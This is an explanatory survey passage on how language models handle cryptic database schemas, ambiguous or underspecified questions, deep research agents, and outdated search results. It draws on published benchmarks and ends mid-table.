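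The newer test by Chowdhury and colleagues used tables from two business customers and German tables from the business software company SAP. The best systems correctly expanded 82.61% and 75.00% of the column names for the two customers, but only 51.89% for SAP, whose tables use names like "vbeln" for a sales document number. An answer counted as correct if its spelling was close enough to the reference, so some slightly wrong answers may have been counted as correct.

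Two systems tied for first place on the SAP tables, each with 89 of 185 names wrong. For 37 of those names, both gave the same wrong expansion. Comparing the two systems' answers would expose many errors but miss these 37. The systems may share errors because they used the same Llama model to write their instructions.

Language models can score much higher on standard text-to-SQL tests than on tests that use company databases. *BIRD-History* (2026) puts the best systems at over 90% on Spider and 80% on BIRD, a harder set. Dave and colleagues report that an agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview scored 91.2% on Spider but solved only 17.0% of the tasks in Spider 2.0, which uses company databases, often with more than a thousand columns. *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (2026) cites a similar test on real company schemas where GPT-4o got nothing right, partly because it chose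 the wrong columns. Both models date from 2024. The company tests are also harder in several ways besides naming, so cryptic names explain only part of the gap.

### Misread meanings in EcoTable

Before anyone can query a collection of loose files, someone has to work out which tables belong together. In *EcoTable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses a language model to decide whether two tables can be joined (matched row by row on a shared column) and to write code that converts their values to a common format. They reviewed 100 errors by hand and sorted them into three classes. The table shows each class as a share of the errors each model made on a task.

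| Task | Error class | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Max | DeepSeek 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | Misread meaning | 68% | 53% | 45% |
| Joining | Missing domain knowledge | 32% | 47% | 55% |
| Converting | Misread meaning | 55% | 70% | 67% |
| Converting | Missing domain knowledge | 32% | 21% | 25% |
| Converting | Code that fails when run | 13% | 9% | 8% |

A model may misread what a column means. For example, it may join a factory's "Internal_Part_Number" to a vendor's "Supplier_Part_Number" because the names are alike and both columns contain values such as "PN-8832", although the two numbering systems are unrelated. A model may also lack the knowledge needed to interpret a code. It can split a ten-digit New York property code correctly and still fail to identify the first digit, 1, as Manhattan.

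Misread meanings were the most frequent class of error, except among DeepSeek's joining errors. Wang and colleagues give three reasons: ambiguous values are common in such files, models reason too freely from general patterns of language, and those patterns favour broad similarity while a join needs an exact match. One model replaced "Google Cloud LLC" with "Alphabet Inc" because Alphabet is the parent company, but the two are separate legal entities in tax filings, so the totals were wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that missing knowledge was rarer because models memorise many facts in pretraining.

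The first two classes can be hard to separate, since the part-number mistake could also count as missing knowledge about the two companies. The percentages don't show how often errors happen. But only failing code is sure to stop the program, and it accounts for 8–13% of the conversion errors. The other errors can leave a table that looks finished, and even a perfect query on that table would carry the mistake into its results.

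### BIRD's hints

BIRD has 12,751 questions about 95 databases and comes with notes that its creators call "evidence". Some of these notes work as data-dictionary entries, already matched to the question that needs them. One question asks for the elements with a double bond in a certain molecule, and according to its note, a double bond is stored as "=" in the column "bond_type". In another note, the Czech phrase "POPLATEK TYDNE" is defined as marking bank accounts with weekly issuance. A third defines an abnormally high result on a blood test as 52 or more.

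In *SEED*, Yun and Lee (2025) argue that the hints make the test unrealistic, because text-to-SQL is meant for people without expert knowledge, who can hardly be expected to supply the code for a double bond. They measured how much the hints help by running existing systems with and without them. They also built SEED, a program that writes its own hints from the schema, the database's description files and sample queries. The figures below are percentages of questions for which the query returned the right result.

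| System and model | No hint | BIRD's hint | SEED's hint (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSL-SQL, GPT-4o | 54.50 | 65.78 | 58.28 |
| CHESS with query testing, GPT-4o-mini | 54.69 | 63.04 | 56.26 |
| DAIL-SQL, GPT-4 | 35.46 | 56.32 | 51.63 |
| CodeS-15B | 44.39 | 55.35 | 56.78 |

BIRD's hints added between 8 and 21 points. Without them, the strongest system in the table got about 11 fewer questions right per hundred. Newer models may need the hints less, but published BIRD scores seldom show whether they do, because most systems receive the hints. When Yun and Lee wrote, all but one of the top 30 entries on BIRD's public ranking used them. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), a test of GPT-5.1, still gives them to the model. A score of 80% on BIRD therefore doesn't show how well a system would do on an undocumented database.

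Some of the hints are wrong, and errors in documentation can lower accuracy about as much as having no documentation. Of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set, 148 have no hint and 105 have a faulty one. One faulty hint gives a status as "restricted" when the database has "Restricted", so a query that follows the hint finds nothing if the comparison is case-sensitive. After Yun and Lee corrected the 105 faulty hints, the accuracy of CodeS-15B on those questions rose from 44.76% to 54.29%.

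SEED's results are mixed. Its hints recovered about a third of the lost accuracy for RSL-SQL and more than three-quarters for DAIL-SQL, and for CodeS-15B they worked better than BIRD's own. But when SEED used another model, DeepSeek-R1, to write the hints, the CHESS system in the table did slightly worse than with no hint at all. Yun and Lee point out that most of what BIRD's hints contain, apart from formulas, is already in the description files or the data. This suggests that a data dictionary helps more when a program picks out the line a question needs.

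### Standard codes

Some codes have published meanings. Hospitals and insurers use the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to record diagnoses, and in its tenth revision E10 is type 1 diabetes and E11 is type 2. Unlike "st = 2", these codes aren't specific to one company, so a model may have learned them in training. But a mistake is just as hard to see, because a query that counts patients with E10 to answer a question about type 2 diabetes will run and return a plausible number.

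Looking the code up in the official list for the right revision would prevent that error. The ninth revision used 250 for diabetes, so a search for E11 alone would miss patients whose records still have the older code.

Models also fail to recognise standard codes. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one column contains "541511" and another "Computer Programming". The number is the North American industry code for custom computer programming, but a model that doesn't recognise it may fail to match the two. Nagarajan and Altman say their documentation tool may do worse on some vocabularies, including medical coding systems. The program trained by Le and colleagues does a different task, assigning ICD codes from doctors' notes. An error in that task enters the database itself, so even a correctly written query could count wrongly coded patients.

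### Data dictionaries and semantic layers

The obvious fix is to give the model the missing definitions. An early test, *KaggleDBQA* (2021), replaced obscure names with clear ones, such as "total federal revenue" for "t_fed_rev", and added column descriptions, which together raised accuracy by 5%. *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* cites a study by Wretblad and colleagues in which descriptions improved accuracy by over 20% on columns with uninformative names. The tests differ in other ways, but definitions should help most where the name explains little.

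Renaming columns has a similar effect, as the "carcinogenic_flag" example showed. *EGREFINE* (2026) objects that tools usually choose new names that sound plausible without checking whether queries improve. It proposes choosing the names that produce the most correct queries. The new names would appear in a "view", a layer over the original tables, so existing programs would keep working. Query correctness is a better standard than plausibility, but measuring it requires a set of questions with known answers, which an undocumented database may not have.

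A program can also profile the data. *DexterSQL* (2026) gives the model examples of what each column contains and how the values are formatted. This should help with "bond_type", because chemists draw a double bond as two lines, so a model could recognise "=". It would help less with "st", whose values could mean almost anything.

Old queries are another source of definitions, because the person who wrote them may have known the codes. *BIRD-History* retrieves fragments of past queries and reports consistent improvements in four existing systems. *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* (Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi, 2025) turns approved queries into templates. When a new question matches an old one, the model has to follow the template, which raised accuracy on recurring questions from about 60% to almost 90%.

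However, the templates leave out the constants, which the model fills in for each question. For the manager's question, the template would be "count customers where st = [number]". This ensures that the query uses the right column, but the model still has to choose between 1 and 2. Matching a question to the wrong template is worse, because the resulting query is certain to be wrong.

A semantic layer sits between the tables and the people who query them, and stores definitions of business terms. Once someone defines "active customer" as a row with st = 2, every later question about active customers uses that definition. Dave and colleagues describe two approaches, a network of linked concepts at LinkedIn and a modelling language from the company Wren AI. The nearest measured evidence that this helps is the gain from BIRD's hints, which supply the same kind of definition one question at a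 time. A semantic layer also makes mistakes consistent. If its author had taken 1 to mean "active", every department would get the same wrong answer, 4,120, and the agreement between their reports would make it look more reliable.

### Documentation written by a model

Nagarajan and Altman estimate that writing a data dictionary by hand costs $15,000–60,000 for a database of 100 tables. Their tool, DBAutoDoc, uses a language model to write the documentation from the data for about $0.70 per 100 tables.

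The tool first collects statistics and up to ten sample values for each column. It then looks for keys, the columns that identify rows and link tables. Next, the model describes each table and column, with a confidence rating, and can use the descriptions of related tables as context. Later rounds revise these descriptions using the model's descriptions of neighbouring tables. The process normally runs for at least two rounds and stops once two of three conditions hold: the descriptions have stopped changing in substance, every confidence rating is above a threshold, or a model classifies the latest changes as cosmetic.

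A wrong description can meet all three conditions. If the model interprets st = 1 as "active" in the first round and nothing in the data contradicts this, the description will be stable and may have a high confidence rating. It can also influence the descriptions of related tables. A wrong guess in a single query makes one answer wrong, but in a data dictionary it becomes the official definition, with nothing to warn later models and employees that it is wrong.

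Nagarajan and Altman report an overall score of 96.1% on AdventureWorks, a sample database with 71 tables. The score combines four measures:

0.35 × 94.2 + 0.30 × 95.0 + 0.20 × 99 + 0.15 × 99 ≈ 96.1

The first two terms are F1 scores for finding the two kinds of key. The last two are the percentages of tables and columns that received a description with a confidence of at least 0.5. These percentages contribute almost 35 points, but Nagarajan and Altman acknowledge that they measure whether the tool produced a description, not whether it is correct. Independent experts had not yet rated the descriptions, though the researchers planned to have them do so.

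The results for keys are stronger evidence, because a program can check a proposed key against the data. If a column in one table is supposed to refer to customers, its values should appear in the customer table. Filters based on such checks, together with further pruning, raised the F1 score for links between tables from 71.7% to 94.2%. A program can't check the meaning of a status code this way, because a column of 1s, 2s and 9s is consistent with many definitions.

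AdventureWorks is also a public database that models have probably seen in training, so Nagarajan and Altman made a new database with cryptic names such as "cst" and "inv_ln". The tool scored 97.6% on finding row identifiers in this database and described every column. They also estimated overall scores of 91–96% on two private databases, but those databases had no answer key to check against. The researchers work for the company behind the tool and its subsidiary, which is another reason to want an independent test.

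The paper acknowledges that the model can hallucinate and recommends expert review of the documentation for safety-critical uses. The tool also accepts descriptions that a person has verified. The model can't overwrite these, and it uses them when describing related tables. Someone who knows the customer table could enter the three meanings of "st" before the first round.

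## Questions with more than one meaning

Someone who asks "Who played Annie?" may mean the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film, each of which had a different actress. A model could ask which film, name all three actresses, or pick a film and answer. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models questions like this. The models nearly always answered straight away, although most of them labelled the majority of the same questions ambiguous when asked to judge whether the questions were ambiguous.

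### The AmbigQA experiment

The questions come from AmbigQA, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2020. They took questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and wrote out the possible readings of each question, with an answer for every reading. Over half of the questions had more than one plausible answer.

Su and Cardie drew 1,000 of these questions at random, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. The ambiguous questions came with 2,460 rewritten versions, about 4.3 each, and each version has only one reading. Su and Cardie distinguish six kinds of ambiguity, plus "other".

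| Kind | What is left open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The time | "Who was the president?" |
| Identity | Which of several people or things with one name | "Who is Ben Stone?" |
| Version | Which form of one work | "Who played Annie?" |
| Scope | The level of detail | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" (a continent, a front or a battle) |
| Semantic | The sense of the words | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" (a translation or a cultural symbol) |
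| Locale | The country or region | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" |

In the first setting, the models had to answer the question. In the second, they had to label it ambiguous or unambiguous and explain why. Su and Cardie ran both settings with the question alone and with Wikipedia passages retrieved for it. In the third part of the study, another model, GPT-5 nano, recorded whether each response from the first setting contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

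The models are old for a paper from May 2026, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025. The exact rates may not hold for current models, so the newer studies below help show whether the pattern has lasted.

### What the models did

Without passages, eight of the ten models correctly labelled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly labelled 54.8% and GPT-4 only 15.0%.

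When the task was to answer, seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the other three answered 86–93%. The models asked clarifying questions in 0.2% to 4.9% of their replies. Adding retrieved passages lowered that rate for eight models and left it unchanged for the other two. The rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers over expressions of doubt, much as Kalai and colleagues do.

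These rates depend on GPT-5 nano's labels, which are inconsistent. By these labels, GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, never refused, and asked something in 0.3% of its replies. So at least 99.2% of its replies must have been plain answers, but GPT-5 nano labelled only 91.7% that way. The labelling errors would have to be very one-sided to hide frequent clarifying questions, but small differences between models are unreliable.

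The labels also have no category for a reply that covers several readings. "Aileen Quinn in the 1982 film, Quvenzhané Wallis in the 2014 one" would count as an answer, just like a reply with one name. The study therefore shows that models rarely ask which reading is meant, but not how often they silently pick one.

Even a perfect clarifying question wouldn't guarantee a right answer. GPT-4.1 correctly answered only 55.0% of the questions rewritten to have a single meaning when given no passages. It answered every meaning correctly for 21.4% of the ambiguous questions.

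### Whether the models "know"

Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. However, a high score on ambiguous questions is weak evidence of recognition, because a model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% on them. Scores on clear questions are needed to rule this out, and many of the models did badly on those.

GPT-4o correctly labelled 462 of the 575 ambiguous questions (80.3%), but it also labelled 263 of the 425 clear questions as ambiguous (61.9%). Of the 725 questions it flagged, 64% were ambiguous, compared with the 57.5% expected from flagging questions at random.

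The difference between the two rates measures how well a model separates the classes. It is zero for a model that labels at random, however often it uses the label "ambiguous", and 100 points for a perfect model. The table gives this difference for six of the models, tested without passages, and how often each asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous.

| Model | Ambiguous questions flagged | Clear questions flagged | Difference (points) | Asked for clarification |
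|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 18.4 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 23.7 | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.5 | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 7.1 | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 24.4 | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 9.1 | 0.5% |

"Knowing" seems too strong a word for any of these models, and it is wrong for Qwen2.5-14B. The rewritten questions are further evidence of this, since GPT-4o called 65% of them ambiguous even though they were rewritten to have only one meaning.

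The true separation may be somewhat better than this. The instructions defined ambiguous questions broadly, including any that could refer to different time periods or contexts, and a strict reader can find a second meaning in most short questions. AmbigQA's annotators may also have missed readings that a model identified.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B asked for clarification more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones (5.4% against 4.9% for Haiku). Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked mainly about ambiguous questions (2.3% against 0.2%), but that amounts to about 13 questions out of 575.

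Su and Cardie also argue that models treat retrieved passages as a sign that a question is answerable, and don't use them to look for other readings. The class-wise figures only partly support this. If passages only made a model more likely to say "unambiguous", correct flags should fall about as much as false alarms. GPT-4o's correct flags fell by 17.9 points but its false alarms fell by 26.1, so the difference between them rose from 18.4 to 26.6. This difference rose for nine of the ten models, and reached 34.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Passages therefore seem to have made most models better at judging ambiguity but less likely to ask about it. This is better evidence for a gap between judgement and behaviour than the 60–80% figures.

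*To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 49 names that belong to both a company and something else, such as Apple, Amazon and Boeing. After checking that every model could describe both meanings, the researchers asked for a property that fits only one, such as a founding year or a date of birth. The question therefore contained enough information for the model to choose the right meaning without asking. The models did so 85.4% of the time when it was the meaning they usually preferred, and 74.5% when it was the other. When asked for the gender of "Amazon", Mixtral replied that a company doesn't have one. The preferred meaning tended to be the more popular one on Wikipedia, a pattern similar to that of the clinical abbreviation "PT", whose dominant meaning is physical therapy.

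### Missing information and reasoning models

A question can have one clear meaning and still lack a fact that the answer depends on. In an example from *AbstentionBench*, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues, who created the test, call this "underspecified context", and use "underspecified intent" for questions like the one about Annie. Their other four scenarios are questions with no known answer, false premises, matters of opinion, and events after the model's training.

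The benchmark has over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Abstention ranged from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost none on MediQ, a medical set with missing patient details. Size hardly helped, as Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

*AbstentionBench* counts a reply as abstaining if it gives a partial answer and points out what is missing, while GPT-5 nano would have marked the same reply as an answer. The two studies' rates are therefore not comparable. The newer benchmark's labels are also imperfect, since the model that assigned them was right on 88% of a hand-checked sample.

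Kirichenko and colleagues found the 24% drop in abstention after reasoning training by comparing two models trained to write out long chains of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built on. Both reasoning models abstained less, even on mathematics and science, which made up much of their extra training. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers more accurate but did not improve abstention on one set of questions and worsened it on another. The written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out.

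In intermediate versions of another model, Tülu 3, training on example replies and then on human preferences improved abstention in most scenarios, though not for underspecified context. The last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, made abstention worse. Every problem in that kind of training has an answer, so the model is never rewarded for noticing that a question has no answer.

Newer reasoning models show the same weakness. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and ordinary versions of six models, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. Some of their test questions were school mathematics problems with one necessary number removed. The ordinary versions did better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions did worse. The reasoning models had usually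 identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued reasoning anyway.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested people and found that they abstained more reliably than the models. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the 83 participants in the analysis first saw examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, then had to label each question as one or the other before writing anything. The models were warned that information might be missing but didn't have to make that choice. The human task is closer to Su and Cardie's labelling setting, so the result doesn't show that people would stop and ask unprompted.

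*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether models noticed that information was missing and whether they abstained. A judge model assessed this from each chain of reasoning and final reply. Leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions. After ordinary reinforcement learning on such questions, Qwen3-Thinking noticed the missing information in 77.8% of them and abstained on 63.6%.

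If the model abstained only where it had noticed something, its remaining failures divide as follows:

noticed but answered anyway: 77.8 − 63.6 = 14.2%

never noticed: 100 − 77.8 = 22.2%

Models sometimes recognise a problem without acting on it, but after this training more of the errors came from not recognising the problem, so getting models to act on what they recognise would fix the smaller share. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Distill gives 12.0% for problems it recognised but didn't act on and 35.3% for problems it didn't recognise.

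### Deep research agents

A deep research agent is a model that runs many searches by itself and writes a long report with citations. Misreading the request wastes more of the user's time here than in a one-line answer, because the user may read several pages before noticing. In October 2026, Wen, Dong and colleagues tested three such agents in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with the same search tools as DR Tulu.

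To find out what people leave out of their questions, Wen and colleagues collected questions from three junior researchers, who kept rephrasing them until a report was satisfactory. In 176 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. Scope (a period, place or population) was missing in 45% of these cases, precise terms in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks to produce 1,922 vaguer versions.

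They sorted the responses into "ask" (the agent asks the user), "assume" (it states an assumption and proceeds) and "unaware" (it proceeds with no sign of having noticed). The table gives the percentages on two of the benchmarks for questions stripped of every removable detail.

| Agent | ResearchQA: ask / assume / unaware | DeepResearch Bench: ask / assume / unaware |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1 / 7.6 / 74.3 | 12.6 / 32.6 / 54.7 |
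| DR Tulu | 0.2 / 12.6 / 87.2 | 1.0 / 51.0 / 48.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2 / 6.0 / 92.8 | 2.0 / 18.0 / 80.0 |

GPT-5.4 asked for clarification far more often than any model in Su and Cardie's study. That may be progress, but the questions it was given were also much vaguer. When Wen and colleagues removed only the scope, such as the time period or population, the question still looked complete, and GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in at most 1.7% of cases on any benchmark.

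One original question was about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score against the original question's criteria fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the benchmarks, removing every detail cut average scores by 26–65%. The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly, so a reader who checked them would find them about as sound as before, even when the report answered a different question.

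No agent could have known about the tonsillectomy, so the lower scores mostly measure how much the missing details mattered. The scoring also penalises agents for asking questions, since a question alone meets few of the criteria for a report. It would be fairer to answer the agent's question and then score its report.

In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption (the "assume" responses) lost more quality than the "unaware" ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents state assumptions mainly when the question is very vague, in which case the assumption itself isn't what lowers the quality. Stating it also has a benefit that the score doesn't measure, because a user who reads "I take this to mean adults" can see at once if the report is about the wrong patients.

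### Listing the readings

A model can answer each reading of an ambiguous question instead of silently guessing one or asking the user to clarify. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to do this. Asked to "show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should write one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers, with a line above each explaining the difference.

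The training data contained only the valid answers to each question, not the readings. The reward depended on the type of question:

ambiguous question: reward = valid answers covered / all valid answers

clear question: reward = correct answers listed / all answers listed

On *Ambrosia*, a set of database questions, the small trained model covered every valid reading for 74.1% of the ambiguous questions. A model with 235 billion parameters, given instructions alone, did so for 18.3%. On a second set of database questions that it hadn't been trained on, the small model covered every reading for 49.1%. Three people checked a sample of the explanations and found that about nine in ten fitted the answers that followed them.

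The method did less well on questions about a passage of text. The model covered every reading for 61.0% of the ambiguous questions, but only 40.7% of the answers it listed for clear questions were correct. With the same instructions and no training, the figure was 40.6%, so training barely reduced the share of incorrect answers.

The reward may explain why. Extra answers cost nothing on an ambiguous question, and Saparina and Lapata used three ambiguous questions for every clear one. Take a model that can't tell the two types apart but can always find both readings of a two-way question. Its average reward would be

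always two answers: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875

always one answer: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625

Listing two answers every time is the better policy for such a model. The database version listed far fewer spurious answers on clear questions (74.7% were correct), probably because running a query is more reliable than comparing the words of two answers.

Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety is at stake, listing unnecessary readings is better than silently choosing the wrong one. That seems right if the user can tell which reading applies. The manager with the undocumented "st" column could choose between "customers who have applied" and "customers with an open account", but not between st = 1 and st = 2. Listing also becomes unwieldy when there are many readings. Saparina and Lapata cap the list at five and suggest asking a clarifying question when there are more.

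### Training models to ask or decline

ACT, a 2025 method, trains models to ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous and to answer when it is clear. Saparina and Lapata compared it with their own method on the text passages. Answers from their method scored 83.0% for similarity to the references, and ACT's scored 75.1%. This doesn't show that listing interpretations works better than asking, because the two methods used different base models and ACT's result also depended on a simulated user.

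Gu and colleagues trained models to decline earlier. Their method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model write a verdict on whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must report that and stop. After training, models abstained almost every time they detected missing information. An early verdict may also help with gaps that models don't detect, but a wrong verdict of "answerable" still leads to an unsupported answer.

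Tsvilodub and colleagues instead penalised reasoning that continued after the model had worked out whether anything was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models kept their ability to answer complete questions. Both results suggest that the damage *AbstentionBench* found comes from what earlier training rewarded, not from reasoning itself. Neither method teaches a model to ask a good question, though. "There is not enough information" counts as a success in both, although asking "How much does she weigh?" would be more useful to the dog's owner.

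### Rewriting the question in full

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to spell out the question before the model answers it. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this could help, using 653 questions with photographs from Korean online forums, such as "How do I remove this?" next to a picture of a ceiling fitting. GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to name the object and the problem, and three people checked and corrected the rewrites.

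Models that can interpret images scored 8 to 22 points higher on the rewritten questions. GPT-5 rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to 43.0%. With web search and the original questions, GPT-5 scored 55.6%, slightly below its score on the rewritten questions without search. A search engine can't look up something that the question calls only "this". With both web search and the rewritten questions, GPT-5 reached 59.7%. A pilot with 100 English questions found smaller gains, of 3 to 7 points.

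However, the rewriting also supplied information that the model would otherwise have had to work out. One question asks whether there are more than three baby dragons, and the rewritten version names the game, *Genshin Impact*, and the character who sets the task, so the model no longer has to recognise the game from the screenshot. The gains therefore show what a well-informed user could achieve by writing more. An automatic rewriter without human checks would probably achieve less.

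Rewriting also works only when the missing detail is available, as it was in these photographs. The question "Who played Annie?" has no accompanying picture to supply it. A program that expanded the question to "Who played Annie in the 1982 film?" would make it clear, but the user may not have meant that film, and the answering model would then have no reason to express uncertainty.

### The cost of a needless question

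A model could avoid misreading requests by always asking for clarification, but few people would put up with it. How often it should ask depends partly on how common ambiguity is. In Su and Cardie's sample, 57.5% of the questions were ambiguous. If the share among some group of users were 20%, and GPT-4o asked for clarification whenever it would label a question ambiguous, the model would ask too often. Out of 1,000 questions, it would ask about 161 of the 200 ambiguous ones and 495 of the 800 clear ones, so about three in four of its requests for clarification would be unnecessary.

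Gu and colleagues build this cost into their reward. On an underspecified question, abstaining earns 1 point and answering 0. On a clear question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and abstaining −1. Let q be the probability that the question is underspecified and p the probability of answering correctly if it is clear. Leaving out the smaller bonus for length, abstaining scores better when

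q − (1 − q) > (1 − q) × p, which means q > (1 + p) / (2 + p)

A model that is certain of its answer to the clear version should abstain only if q is above two-thirds. In the 20% example, a question that GPT-4o flagged would have a q of about 0.25, so the model should answer under this reward.

Like the fixed penalty for wrong answers, this reward ignores how much harm an error does. If a misreading costs the user W minutes, a clarifying question costs Q minutes, and the model's preferred reading is wrong with probability m, asking saves time on average when

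m × W > Q

Suppose a clarifying question takes half a minute. If a research report on the wrong patients would waste an hour, asking is worthwhile once the risk of a misreading exceeds 1 in 120. Misreading "Who played Annie?" might waste one minute, so the risk would have to exceed one half, and naming all three actresses would be quicker than asking.

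## Search results that mix old and current facts

A language model can still answer a clear question wrongly if a search program returns an old page alongside the current one. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), short for "How Outdated information Harms Retrieval-Augmented Generation", is a benchmark that measures how often this happens.

### Questions from changes to Wikipedia

Ouyang and colleagues compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. A "diff" program, which compares versions of a text, found 3.7 million pairs of sentences that differed between one snapshot and the next. Simple rules removed spelling corrections and common rewordings, and a small trained model removed other edits that didn't change the facts, leaving about 134,000 pairs. Llama-3.1-70B then wrote a question for each pair, with a current answer from the new sentence and an outdated one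 from the old.

One question is "Who is the current Master of the Horse?", which refers to a post in the British royal household. The outdated answer, from the June snapshot, is Lord de Mauley, and the current one, from July, is Lord Ashton of Hyde. After quality checks, the benchmark had 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents, including old and new versions of the same articles.

The dates show when an article changed, which may be long after the fact itself changed. The median income listed for Otago, New Zealand, goes from $30,000 in October 2024 to $39,100 in November. Incomes don't rise by 30% in a month, so an editor probably replaced an old figure.

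The researchers tested models on 10,000 of the questions. The prompt gave today's date as 1 November 2024, along with the date each document was last modified. It asked for an answer that was current as of that date, or "Unsure" if the model wasn't sure. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* that choosing the newest document is enough to answer such questions correctly.

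### One outdated passage

Ouyang and colleagues used the +1/0/−1 score described earlier. Given one current and one outdated passage, Llama-3.1-70B was right in 83.0% of cases and wrong in 10.1%, for a score of 72.95. The score was about 89 when the second passage was a distracting one that was similar to the question but didn't answer it.

The next table compares two sets of seven passages. The first set contains the current passage and six distracting ones. The second is the same, except that an outdated passage replaces one of the distracting ones. The GPT-4o figures come from a smaller test of 1,000 questions.

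| Model | Right, none outdated | Wrong, none outdated | Right, one outdated | Wrong, one outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.6% | 4.6% | 79.8% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 70.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74.9% | 4.6% | 54.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 5.1% | 79.9% | 16.3% |

A single outdated passage made wrong answers three to five times as common but did little to increase "Unsure" answers. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell by 12.8 points, and 11.3 of those points became wrong answers rather than "Unsure". Distracting passages did far less harm, probably because they contain no competing answer. Increasing their number from one to six lowered the same model's accuracy by only about one point.

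Llama-3.1-70B also graded the answers, including its own. Its grading was almost perfect in a manual check, so its role as grader is unlikely to explain such large differences.

### The order of the passages

Changing the order of the same seven passages also changed the scores.

| Model | Most relevant first | Newest first | Oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 75.1 | 51.2 |
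| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2 | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.4 | −2.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o | 63.6 | 60.9 | 61.4 |

With the newest passage first, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 37.92% of questions right and 40.69% wrong, so its exact score was −2.77. A program that always prints "Unsure" would do better, with a score of zero. Ouyang and colleagues call the model's result worse than random guessing, but a random name or number would almost always be wrong and would score far lower.

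The results with just two passages suggest that order matters because each model favours a particular position, even though both passages carry dates. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 61.5 when the current passage came last and 7.8 when it came first. Llama-3.1-70B scored 61.0 when the current passage came last and 83.9 when it came first. A company that found the best order for one model would have to test again after switching to another.

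### An outdated passage on its own

Without any documents, the models mostly answered "Unsure". Llama-3.1-70B did so on 62.0% of the questions and was wrong on 28.6%. Given an outdated passage and a distracting one, it was wrong on 83.1%. Qwen-2.5-7B went from 2.1% wrong to 71.2%. When a search engine chose the documents, the models also gave more wrong answers if it found only the outdated version than if it found neither the outdated nor the current version.

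This test is strict, since nothing in the context contradicts the old page. A five-month-old page about a royal office is usually still right, and a model that replied "Unsure" every time would be too cautious to be useful. "Lord de Mauley, as of June 2024" would be a better answer, but the prompt asked for as few words as possible and offered "Unsure" as the only way to express doubt. Another version of the test allowed long answers, but its prompt ended with a line that introduced the answer as the most up-to-date information "as of today". Neither version shows whether a model would include a date if the prompt didn't constrain its wording.

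### Whether models notice outdated answers

Ouyang and colleagues also showed models the documents with a proposed answer and asked whether it was the most current one. They tested both the current and the outdated answer, then compared the judgements with the model's own answers to the same questions. The results for Llama-3.1-70B were as follows.

| Proposed answers the model judged current | Right | Unsure | Wrong |
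|---|---|---|---|
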